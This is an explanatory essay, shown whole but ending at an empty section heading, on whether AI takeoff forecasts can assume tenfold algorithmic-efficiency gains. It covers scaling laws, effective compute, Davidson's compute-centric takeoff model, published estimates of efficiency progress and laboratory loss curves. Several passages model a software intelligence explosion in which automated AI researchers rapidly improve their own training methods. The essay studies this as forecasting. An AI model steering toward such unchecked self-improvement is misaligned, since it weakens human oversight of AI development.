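# Can AI forecasts assume that tenfold gains in algorithmic efficiency are easy to find?

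## What a tenfold efficiency gain is and how forecasts use it

Algorithmic efficiency is the performance an AI developer gets from a given amount of computing power. It has risen so much since companies began building large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that a developer can now match an older model with a small fraction of the computation used to train it. Most people who forecast AI progress expect efficiency to keep rising, and they often measure the gains in factors of ten. A tenfold gain means training an equally good model with a tenth of the computation, and forecasters expect one such gain to follow another.

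The assumption matters most in forecasts of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. Chip factories and data centres take years to build, so a forecaster who expects a fast takeoff, lasting months or a few years, usually has to assume that much of the progress will come from better methods on existing hardware. It is hard to settle whether developers can count on tenfold gains, partly because people use the phrase "tenfold gain" for several different claims.

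### Compute, loss and the curve between them

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Researchers calculate it by taking the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next, flipping the sign and averaging over the text. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a loss of about 2.08, the natural logarithm of 8.

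Some laboratories report perplexity, which is 8 in this example, or log-perplexity, which is another name for the loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), treats perplexity and loss as equivalent and describes pretraining as building a data compressor, because a model that predicts a text well can also be used to store it in less space.

Loss figures can be compared only when they are measured on the same text. The OpenAI series that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed for the evaluation group METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* was measured on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code, so it cannot be compared with losses on web pages. Pretraining loss also does not reflect post-training, the later stage, including reinforcement learning, that shapes a model's behaviour and reasoning. Kaplan (2026) makes this point for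 Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and notes that models learn to solve science problems and write code during post-training.

For one fixed training method, loss falls along a smooth curve as training compute rises. Researchers train several models of different sizes, plot the losses and fit a scaling law, commonly of the form

L = E + A·C^(−α)

where L is the loss and C the training compute. E is the irreducible loss, the part that no amount of compute would remove, because text is never fully predictable. A and α are fitted constants: A sets how far above that floor the curve sits, and α how quickly it comes down.

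Since α is small, even a slight reduction in loss takes much more compute. In an invented example, E = 1.70, α = 0.15, and a model trained with 10^25 FLOP has a loss of 1.90, which is 0.20 above the floor. Ten times the compute multiplies that 0.20 by 10^(−0.15), or about 0.71, which leaves 0.14 and a total loss of 1.84. The tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.06, so a new method that achieves the same drop without more compute counts as a tenfold efficiency gain. Measurement errors are magnified too. With these values, a 1% error in the distance above the floor becomes an error of nearly 7% in the estimated compute.

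### From a better method to effective compute

An efficiency gain is the factor by which a new training method cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. If the new method needs only C/f(C) to match what the old method reached with compute C, the gain is f(C). For example, if a developer trains a model with 10^26 FLOP and a year later uses a better architecture and cleaner data to train an equally good one with 10^25 FLOP, then f(10^26) = 10. The developer can use the gain to reduce its compute use, but frontier developers more often use the same amount of compute as before to train a better model.

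Forecasters put both cases on one scale using effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the accumulated efficiency gain over some reference method. The new run used 10^25 FLOP and matched a 10^26 FLOP run, so its effective compute is 10^26 FLOP. If the next method adds a threefold gain, a 10^25 FLOP run will have an effective compute of 3 × 10^26 FLOP. In an essay on software progress, the research group Epoch AI draws the gain as a leftward shift of the whole curve. Software progress here means all efficiency gains that don't come from hardware, whether they come from algorithms or data.

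A tenfold gain can come from one discovery or from several smaller improvements multiplied together. Thirteen improvements of 20% each multiply to a little over ten, as do three and a third doublings. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that every frontier company regularly finds such multipliers, many around 1.2, some around 2, and occasionally one around 10.

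If the new method changes only A, the gain f is the same at every C, and "tenfold" describes it completely. If the method changes α to a new value α′, the gain is proportional to C^(1 − α/α′). Raising the exponent from 0.15 to 0.16, for example, makes the gain about 15% larger with every tenfold rise in C, so it doubles over five orders of magnitude (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten). This gain is scale-dependent, so a developer who already has the method can become more efficient by buying more chips, without inventing anything new. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach and colleagues, attributes most of the past decade's pretraining improvement to scale-dependent gains.

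If a new method lowers E, then once its loss drops below the old floor, no amount of compute would let the old method match it, and the gain is formally infinite. Something similar happens when the old method breaks at large scale. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Jerry Han argue that improvements to models did less to save compute than to make larger amounts of it usable, because big runs used to become unstable or run out of memory. The gain from those improvements is measured against an old-method run that nobody could have finished.

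Epoch AI built its economic model of automation, *GATE* (2025), on effective compute. Its developers list among the limitations that this reduces algorithmic progress to a single dimension and misses how improvements vary with scale. The size of a gain also depends on how "the same performance" is measured. Byrnes expects better data to improve benchmark scores and practical performance but not perplexity, so a tenfold gain at equal loss is different from a tenfold gain at equal benchmark score.

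### Cheaper answers and faster chips

Two other kinds of progress also lower costs and can be mistaken for gains in training efficiency. The first makes it cheaper to run a finished model (inference). The price of an answer of fixed quality can fall sharply while the cost of training the best models stays the same. For example, a company can train a large model, train a small one to imitate it (distillation), and sell customers the use of the small one. Byrnes thinks distillation is the main reason the inference compute needed for a given quality has dropped about threefold a year.

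The other is better hardware. A new chip provides more FLOP per dollar but doesn't change how many FLOP a method needs. Engineers also try to use more of each chip's theoretical speed, and these gains are easy to miscount. Byrnes imagines a company that uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed, buys more chips, drops to 40% because the connections between them can't keep up, and then gets back to 60% through clever programming. The company may count that recovery as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. An outsider who has already counted the extra chips at 60% would then count the same improvement twice. These gains are also limited, since nobody can use more than 100% of a chip's theoretical speed.

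The cost of training can fall by much more than algorithmic efficiency improves. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat project matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Its training cost $73, against roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 at the time, a drop by a factor of about 600 in seven years. Byrnes guesses that this might break down into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 2.5 from fitting the code to the hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms and 8 from better data. Only the algorithms and the data reduce the number of operations, so on this guess the efficiency gain was around 40. A forecast that multiplied 600 by the growth in computing power per dollar would be far too high, because the 600 already includes cheaper hardware.

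### Three readings of "10x is available"

Even when the quantity is defined, forecasters who say that a tenfold gain is available can mean that efficiency improves at a steady rate, that a reserve of improvements remains to be found, or that the gain could come in a burst.

The steady rate is the claim that efficiency improves by some factor every year and will keep doing so. Epoch AI's essay gives a best guess of about tenfold a year, including post-training, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, an essay series that made the case for very powerful AI by 2027, put algorithmic efficiency gains at half an order of magnitude a year, or tenfold every two years. A rate alone does not show what produced the gains, which could be a stream of new ideas, growing spending on data, or older ideas that help more as training runs get bigger.

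A reserve means that a tenfold gain exists now and that a developer could soon get it with the hardware already in place. Byrnes describes two schools of thought on this. One, which he loosely associates with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, holds that people working on a machine-learning problem very quickly get close to the highest efficiency their data and hardware allow, unless the paradigm changes. The other holds that there are always very many improvements left to find, that together they would raise efficiency by orders of magnitude, and that finding them takes thousands of person-years. Byrnes leans towards the first view.

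A reserve can also consist of known methods that a developer has not yet used. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous gw (2026) interprets the sudden fall in OpenAI's loss in early 2026 as the result of two years of ordinary research that the company applied all at once after trouble with scaling up. For a developer behind the frontier, the reserve includes everything competitors already do. Adopting those methods yields a catch-up gain, which makes that developer more efficient but does not advance the frontier.

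Aschenbrenner expects the burst to come after AI takes over AI research, with automated researchers compressing a decade of algorithmic progress, five orders of magnitude or more, into a year. The five comes from multiplying the past rate, half an order of magnitude a year, by ten years. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025), gives a median estimate of about six orders of magnitude in the first year after full automation, if the company goes as fast as it can. He speculates that each factor of ten would give three times as many copies of the AI, each running 1.25 times as fast and ranking twenty times higher among human professionals (for example, moving from 1,000th best engineer to 50th best). Six such steps would turn 20,000 copies working at 50 times human speed into some 20 million working at 200 times. The Epoch AI essay has the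 higher guess for the present rate, but it gives only about a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude in a year.

Given that contrast, evidence for one reading does not necessarily support another. Efficiency could be rising quickly today with no burst later, if today's rate depends on ever larger training runs. For faster researchers to produce a millionfold burst, at least a millionfold gain must remain to be found, and research effort must be what limits progress now.

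### How the number enters a takeoff forecast

Tom Davidson's report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), is the clearest example of a forecast that uses efficiency gains. Davidson defines takeoff as the period from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could do all of them. This starts earlier than the usual definition. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, Davidson ranks every present or future AI system by the effective compute used to train it, with the state of the art in 2020 as the reference method.

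The forecast is then distance divided by speed. For the distance, Davidson's best guess is that 10^32 FLOP of effective compute gives AI that can do 20% of tasks and 10^36 gives AI that can do everything. The gap is four orders of magnitude, though he finds anything from one to eight plausible. For the speed, he splits the effective compute of the largest training run into three factors:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

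Because the factors multiply, their growth rates add. Software is the accumulated efficiency gain, so doubling it moves the world as far along the scale as doubling the hardware budget. In Davidson's simple version, crossing the gap with human researchers alone takes eight years, at an average of half an order of magnitude a year.

Software contributes little of that. Davidson deliberately chose a cautious figure for past progress, a doubling every two and a half years. For the period of heavy investment, he forecasts a doubling about every 2.2 years, or some 0.13 orders of magnitude a year. Other assumptions about software change the result a lot. If one tenfold gain is available and used at once, it removes a quarter of the distance and saves two years. If software instead improves tenfold every year, the total speed rises to nearly 1.4 orders of magnitude a year and the eight years fall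 to about three, before any AI has helped with the research.

In the full model, AI does help with research, which can produce a burst of progress. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more research tasks. When it can do half of them, the human researchers move to the other half, and research output at least doubles. That speeds up software progress, which raises effective compute, which automates more tasks. Astral Codex Ten reproduces one of Davidson's rough estimates for the point when AI matches humans. Suppose 20,000 good researchers now double software efficiency every two years, so that a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years, and suppose it takes a hundred times as many, 4 million, by the time AI matches humans. A company that has just trained such an AI could run 100 million copies on a tenth of its training hardware. Dividing 4 million researcher-years among 100 million copies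 gives about two weeks for the next doubling, though Davidson allows a month.

That calculation covers one doubling of efficiency, and the next will take more research. Returns to research, written r, are the percentage growth in software efficiency for each 1% growth in cumulative research input. If doubling all the research ever done doubles efficiency, r is 1, and if it quadruples efficiency, r is 2. When r is above 1, AI that improves its own software on roughly fixed hardware makes each doubling come sooner than the last, which is called a software intelligence explosion, whereas when r is below 1, each doubling takes longer and progress eventually dies down. Davidson's fitted value was 1.25, and later estimates fall both above and below 1.

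### Five premises

A forecaster who argues that takeoff will be fast because developers keep finding tenfold gains relies on five premises, each of which could be false even if the others are true.

1. Gains of this size have occurred. The evidence is a set of measured rates, some from public models and some from laboratories' own records, and the answer depends on whether people measure loss or benchmark scores.
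2. They came from discoveries that researchers can repeat. A single change of architecture, a better data set or the imitation of a stronger model can each produce a large measured gain without promising another.
3. More remain within reach. Past gains may have used up most of what there was to find, or may have barely dented it.
4. Developers can find them without much more compute. If an idea pays off only in very large runs, or if only large experiments show which ideas work, then progress in software waits for hardware.
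5. They would make takeoff fast. Even a plentiful supply of gains shortens takeoff only if AI researchers can find them quickly enough to outrun the rising difficulty.

Not every forecast needs all five. A forecast that extends a steady rate of gains over years in which data centres keep growing can still hold if the gains take more compute to find, but a forecast of a software intelligence explosion cannot, because the hardware in that scenario barely grows.

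## Measured rates of improvement in publicly documented models

The first premise is that tenfold efficiency gains have occurred. Researchers outside the big laboratories can test this only on models whose developers have published details such as their size, amount of training data and scores. One way is to pick a level of performance and track the least compute anyone has needed to reach it. The other is to fit an equation to many models of different sizes and dates that divides the improvement between added compute and better methods.

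Both methods give total gains well above tenfold, but their estimates of how long a single tenfold gain takes range from a few months to several years.

### A fixed target: AlexNet, 2012 to 2019

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, applied the first method to image recognition. Their target was the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current interest in neural networks. AlexNet's five best guesses include the right label for 79.1% of the test photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection. Hernandez and Brown took open-source versions of later designs, trained most of them from scratch, and counted the arithmetic operations each needed to reach that accuracy.

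By 2019 the number of operations needed for training had fallen by a factor of 44. The most efficient design, EfficientNet-b0, needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images and half as many operations per pass. A 44-fold gain over seven years is about 1.7-fold a year, or one tenfold gain every 4.3 years. Moore's law, the old trend in chip improvement, would have given a factor of 11 over the same period.

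Hernandez and Brown's measurement is the most direct public evidence for the premise because it rests on counted operations and needs no extrapolation, but the exact figure is uncertain. AlexNet's original developers made 90 passes through the data, although 62 would have been enough for 78.8% accuracy. If they had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a 30-fold gain. Hernandez and Brown also changed the schedule for reducing the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments a network makes as it trains. The usual schedule cuts the rate sharply every 30 passes, and many networks trained that way reached the target accuracy at exactly pass 31. A smoother schedule often made the measured efficiency two to four times higher, although it hardly changed the networks' final accuracy.

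The rate also varied by task. The pace was similar for a stricter image-recognition target, but in translation a 2017 transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) matched a 2014 system with 61 times less compute, a gain of nearly fourfold a year. Every target was an old one, so the 44-fold saving on matching AlexNet doesn't measure how much the same designs saved a developer trying to build the best network of 2019.

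### A fitted equation: language models, 2012 to 2023

For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used the second method. They collected more than 400 models that researchers had tested on three standard bodies of text, and found the necessary details for about 231. Their starting point was a scaling law that treats model size and data separately:

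L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants, and E is again the irreducible loss. They added time to this formula by assuming that better methods act like extra parameters and extra data, and that both effects grow by a fixed percentage a year. For example, a 2020 model might reach the loss that a 2015 model would have needed five times the data to reach. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so the two growth rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute.

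The team tried about 90 variants of this equation and checked how well each predicted models left out of the fit. Across the variants, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 7.5 months, which is a threefold gain each year or a tenfold gain every 2.1 years. The 95% interval for the halving time is 1.7 to 22.5 months, so a tenfold gain could take from under six months to more than six years, though the researchers doubt the fast end of that range.

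The paper's best-known number, a gain of about 22,000-fold, comes from applying the 7.5-month halving time to the years from 2014 to 2023. (The data begin in 2012, but the earliest model with known training compute is from 2014.) Nobody has observed a gain that large. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues point out that their data contain no gain of even 10,000-fold, which is unsurprising because early researchers didn't train language models on enormous amounts of compute. They also caution that some methods help only at large scale, so a small model with every modern improvement might not match a much bigger old one. The 22,000-fold figure is best read as a rate of threefold a year, compounded over nine years.

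One discovery in their data comes close to a tenfold gain. When they gave transformers a separate term in the equation, they estimated that switching to that architecture reduced the compute needed by a factor of 9.6 (90% interval 4.3 to 34.5), equal to about two years of progress at the average rate. They also compared the pace of progress before and after various dates. It was markedly faster after the start of 2017, but other dates made little difference, and they had too few models to detect a modest change.

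In Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu had earlier used the statistical method on about a hundred image-recognition models. They estimated that efficiency doubled every nine months, or grew 2.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months for the doubling time. Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months, or 1.7-fold a year, falls within that interval. Image recognition is the only field where researchers have used both methods.

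### Estimates for recent models

Those text collections are a poor guide to modern chatbots, so newer estimates use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. But models soon get nearly everything right on any one benchmark, and two models with no benchmark in common can't be compared directly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It gives each model a single capability number and each benchmark a difficulty, and assumes that the score rises along an S-shaped curve as capability increases relative to difficulty, reaching 50% when the two are equal. Researchers can use this scale to look for a later model that matches an earlier one with less compute, even if the two were tested on different benchmarks.

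The paper's three methods of estimating yearly efficiency gains from this scale gave different results. The main method gave sixfold, a simpler regression gave twentyfold, and direct comparison of matching models gave about tenfold, with individual results ranging from twofold to 400-fold.

Aaron Scher's *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (2025) tracked the least compute used to train a model at each of several capability levels. Epoch AI's survey reports Scher's overall guess as twentyfold a year, lower than the 60× in the title. The method counts catch-up gains, so it records rapid progress when a company uses methods that were already common to match the results of a competitor's wasteful training run.

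Epoch AI uses GPT-5 and Grok 4 to show that a trend line fitted to a handful of models can give an absurd rate of improvement. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million-fold, in a year.

The table converts the main estimates to yearly rates. Some of the ranges are statistical intervals, while others reflect the spread between models or an author's judgement.

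| Estimate | Data and method | Central rate per year | Range | Time for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Images, fixed target | 1.7× | none given | 4.3 years |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Images, fitted equation | 2.5× | 1.4× to 8× | 2.5 years |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Text prediction, fitted equation | 3× | 1.4× to 130× | 2.1 years |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, main approach | Benchmarks, fitted equation | 6× | 2× to 50× | 1.3 years |
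| Ho, Denain and colleagues, direct comparison | Benchmarks, matching models | 10× | 2× to 400× | 1 year |
| Scher, overall guess | Benchmarks, least compute | 20× | 2× to 200× | 9 months |

Anson Ho, who worked on both of the Ho papers, surveyed this literature for Epoch AI. Including error bars, the estimates in the survey range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho's best guess is the tenfold a year mentioned earlier, with an 80% interval in which a tenfold gain takes between seven months and a little over three years. Ho calls the evidence shoddy and says the guess might change from one day to the next. The argument for "several times a year" is that different approaches all give rapid rates and that figures from AI companies are similar. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch AI's researchers produced several of the estimates and public figures for training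 compute are scarce.

One of Ho's examples doesn't need a large data set. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b, a small model it released in 2025, with about as much compute as it had used for GPT-3 in 2020, but the newer model does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. One can estimate how much more compute the old methods would have needed to match its score from how MMLU scores rise with compute among OpenAI's other non-reasoning models. The estimate implies that efficiency improved two- to fivefold a year, or about 30- to 3,000-fold over five years. Even the low end is more than tenfold, although a good score on one test may owe a lot to training data that resembles the test.

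Ho also gives a reason to doubt the higher rates. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, came out almost six years apart. If efficiency had grown tenfold a year, training methods would have become about a million times more efficient in that time, yet the two models' designs are fairly similar. Better data may account for much of the difference, and so may methods whose benefits grow with scale.

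Official summaries tend to use lower figures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the improvement at roughly two- to sixfold a year, citing a 2024 study. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) simulated whether a software intelligence explosion would occur and found that uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress mattered more than uncertainty about all the other inputs combined. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

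### Who gets the big budgets

A more basic problem with fitting equations to public models is that methods have improved while budgets have grown for years, so it is hard to tell which one lowered the loss. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which makes their estimate noisy but doesn't by itself bias it upward or downward.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, identifies a source of bias in these estimates. The fitted equation gives all models from the same year the same efficiency, but some laboratories have better methods than others. Laboratories can also judge their methods, for example from small experiments, before they decide how much compute and data to use. Differences in method that the equation leaves out can therefore be correlated with differences in compute and data.

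The estimated efficiency gain from a given drop in loss is larger when the data exponent β is smaller, meaning that extra data appears to help less. Suppose that better methods cut the reducible loss (the part above the floor E) by about 4% in a year, with the amount of data unchanged. The efficiency gain is the factor by which a developer would have had to increase the data to get the same reduction with the old methods. That factor is 1.11 if β is 0.37 and 2.7 if β is 0.04.

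If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, the equation attributes some of the gains from methods to data, so it overstates the value of data and underestimates progress. The estimate of progress is too high if those laboratories use less data, because the equation then understates the value of data. Whitfill gives a hypothetical example of this second case, in which Anthropic's methods are so much better than xAI's that it can release the leading model with a modest data set and has no reason to gather a huge one.

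Whitfill thinks it is hard to know which pattern is more common, but one comparison suggests that the rate of progress has been overestimated. In experiments that kept the training method fixed, researchers found a β of around 0.37. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04, roughly a ninth of that. As a first pass, Whitfill suggests that their rate of progress could be about nine times too high. The correction applies to the logarithmic growth rate, so dividing by nine would turn a threefold gain each year into a gain of about 1.13-fold. A tenfold gain would then take 19 years instead of two.

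Whitfill does not claim that the true rate is that low. The two values of β could differ for many other reasons, and Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data. Whitfill also ran simulations with the real dates and data-set sizes from their study, setting the true rate of improvement in data efficiency at 45% a year. When the correlation between better methods and larger data sets was 0.5, the equation gave an estimate of only 16.5%. When the correlation was −0.5, the estimate was 93%. The exact figures depend on how much the laboratories' methods are assumed to differ, but a moderate correlation can halve or double the estimate.

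The objection weakens the yearly rate much more than the premise that tenfold gains have occurred. Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold figure comes from training runs with a fixed target, so it doesn't depend on an estimated data exponent. The most pessimistic correction, 1.13-fold a year, is also hard to reconcile with the gpt-oss-20b comparison. At that rate, OpenAI's methods would have become less than twice as efficient in five years, which seems too little to explain such a large difference in scores. Ho calls Whitfill's point potentially devastating but still considers several-fold yearly progress more likely than not. As a remedy, Whitfill proposes running experiments that vary compute and methods independently, or finding cases where something unrelated to a laboratory's methods changed its budget.

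### Post-training and training for the test

Most of these estimates largely reflect pretraining, because developers rarely publish how much compute they use for post-training. The missing data can bias an estimate either way. Measuring only how well models predict text leaves out any efficiency gained in post-training. Benchmark scores reflect those gains, but a study that uses them without counting post-training compute understates the compute needed to train the model.

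Going by the available estimates, post-training gains can be large. Epoch AI's survey includes an estimate that the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, brought a gain of roughly tenfold on science and mathematics benchmarks. Another estimate is that individual post-training techniques bring gains of 5- to 30-fold. These are one-off gains, so converting them to a yearly rate requires knowing how often such techniques appear. The only yearly figure in the survey is an informal estimate of threefold from Anthropic, which gave no reasoning for it. Ho's guess of tenfold a year includes post-training, so part of it rests on judgement.

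Progress in capabilities has sped up since reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability, tested how well each curve predicted later models, and found an acceleration in three of the measures. Separate trends for ordinary and reasoning models described the data best, with the reasoning trend starting higher and rising two to three times as fast. An estimate based on models up to 2023 misses this acceleration. But the faster trend doesn't mean that training efficiency is improving two to three times as fast, because companies also began to use more compute for reinforcement learning and for letting models think longer.

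The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and companies have focused their training. The fourth, based on unusual machine-learning tasks that allow only five attempts and no outside tools, did not accelerate, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. One would expect this difference if some of the progress came from training for particular kinds of test. Ho, Denain and colleagues found weak signs of the same thing. Several Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted and worse on an image benchmark, where Gemini models did better than predicted.

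If companies train for benchmarks, efficiency estimates based on benchmarks are too high. Ho expects the effect to be small, because models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), a study of AI prices, gives reason for more caution. Zhu built a price index that uses benchmark scores to adjust for quality, then removed the benchmarks flagged for contamination, meaning that models may have seen the questions during training. The ranking of models barely changed, with a correlation of 0.998, but the index moved by 0.49 log points a year, compared with a headline fall of 0.73. Efficiency estimates rely on the same kind of scale, so the measured distance between models, and therefore the measured rate of progress, can depend heavily on the choice of tests even if everyone agrees on the ranking.

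### Why a 13-fold fall in cost is a different measurement

In September 2026 Epoch AI published a figure that seems to confirm Ho's guess. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. It summarises a longer report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), which tracks the cheapest way to reach various scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter. For example, the price of answering PhD-level science questions with 75% accuracy dropped from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

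These are the costs of running finished models. A developer can lower them by using more compute in training, for instance by training a small model for much longer than usual so that it performs like a larger one. This would count as progress in the 13-fold figure but as a step backwards in a measure of training efficiency.

Besides algorithmic efficiency, prices reflect faster chips, better use of them and competition between sellers. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given score falls at an annual rate of about 75-fold when a model first reaches it, and 4.7-fold two years later. One explanation they offer is that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors match it.

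Price estimates also depend heavily on the test and the method. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the price of a given level of performance fell 10- to 1,000-fold a year, and another study in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another. Zhu's quality-adjusted price index roughly halved in a year, but Zhu found that the price per completed task had stopped falling because reasoning models use more tokens, which cancelled out the lower price per token.

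In Davidson's simple calculation, takeoff lasts nearly five years if training efficiency improves threefold a year. Using the 13-fold figure as the annual rate instead, with his other assumptions unchanged, would shorten takeoff to less than three years, but part of that reduction would come from counting cheaper chips twice.

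## What laboratories' own loss records show

A developer can track its own progress more simply than outsiders can, by running all its models on the same text and comparing the losses. OpenAI published a record of this kind on 22 November 2026, and Anthropic published one on 4 December. Both show a large fall in loss since 2023, but neither gives the training compute used for each model, so outsiders can't tell how much of the fall came from better methods.

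### The two records

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 base models, which have been pretrained but not post-trained, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of the training data. GPT-3.5 has a loss of about 0.99 on this text and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, lists values for several later OpenAI models and for Anthropic's Claude models.

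| Model | Date | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, on its own code** | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 |
| **Anthropic, on different text** | | |
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
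| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

A loss of 0.91 means GPT-4 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 40%. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the probability is about 47%.

Almost all of that improvement is recent. The blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. GPT-4.5, a much larger model, was the exception. Loss began to fall quickly with GPT-5.3.

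Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines, joined at February 2026, to the released models' losses. The loss falls by 0.022 a year along the earlier line and by 0.156 a year along the later one, 7.1 times as fast. METR now gives a range of 4 to 10 times, depending on the choice of fit, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. The ratio is unstable partly because a straight line fits the years before 2026 badly. At 0.022 a year, the loss would fall by about 0.07 over that period, less than it fell between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone. The record looks more like a steep drop, a long plateau and another steep drop.

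Anthropic's curve has no comparable plateau. The listed values show a milder change than the sharp downward turn in 2026 that 机器之心 describes. The loss fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.025 a year from there to Mythos Preview, and roughly 0.02 to 0.03 a year from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, depending on whether Fable 5.2 dates to September or November, on which reports differ. The acceleration is clear only if unreleased models are included. From Mythos Preview to the November internal model, the loss fell by about 0.043 a year. That comparison overstates the acceleration, because the older models also existed inside the company for a while before their release.

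Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, because the companies used different text and different units.

### Converting a fall in loss into effective compute

The scaling law L = E + A·C^(−α) makes it possible to ask how much more compute the old method would have needed to reach the new loss. Solving it for C at both losses and dividing one by the other removes A:

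ratio of effective compute = ((old loss − E) / (new loss − E))^(1/α)

OpenAI has not published the irreducible loss E or the exponent α for its code data, so any values put into this formula for them are illustrative. Loss fell from 0.91 for GPT-4 to roughly 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra. If E is 0 and α is 0.05, the ratio is (0.91/0.76)^20, or about 37. If E is 0.4 and α is 0.15, it is (0.51/0.36)^6.67, or about 10.

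The estimate can change much more than that. Raising the irreducible loss from 0.4 to 0.6 while keeping the exponent at 0.15 increases the ratio from 10 to about 82. Swapping the exponents between the two examples gives a ratio of 3.3 with no irreducible loss and more than 1,000 with an irreducible loss of 0.4. Those swapped pairs are less plausible, because a researcher who assumes a higher irreducible loss when fitting a curve to a set of training runs will also get a larger exponent. But because the ratio depends so heavily on the assumed curve, a fall in loss doesn't by itself determine a compute figure, however precisely OpenAI measured it.

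As a rough check, the illustrative curves do not fit the results for GPT-4.5. Outsiders estimate that OpenAI used about ten times as much compute for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4, yet the loss fell only from 0.91 to 0.876. On the two curves, that drop would require only 2.1 or 1.6 times as much compute. Either the run got much less out of its hardware than it should have, or the true curve is far flatter than both examples. A disappointing run seems more likely, because if the curve were flat enough to fit GPT-4.5 with no change of method, the fall to 0.76 would be equivalent to using more than 50,000 times the compute, which is hard to believe.

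According to overfeed.news, OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" when the loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take another sevenfold increase in effective compute on the curve without a floor, and about a fourfold increase on the curve with one.

### Why compute growth has to come out first

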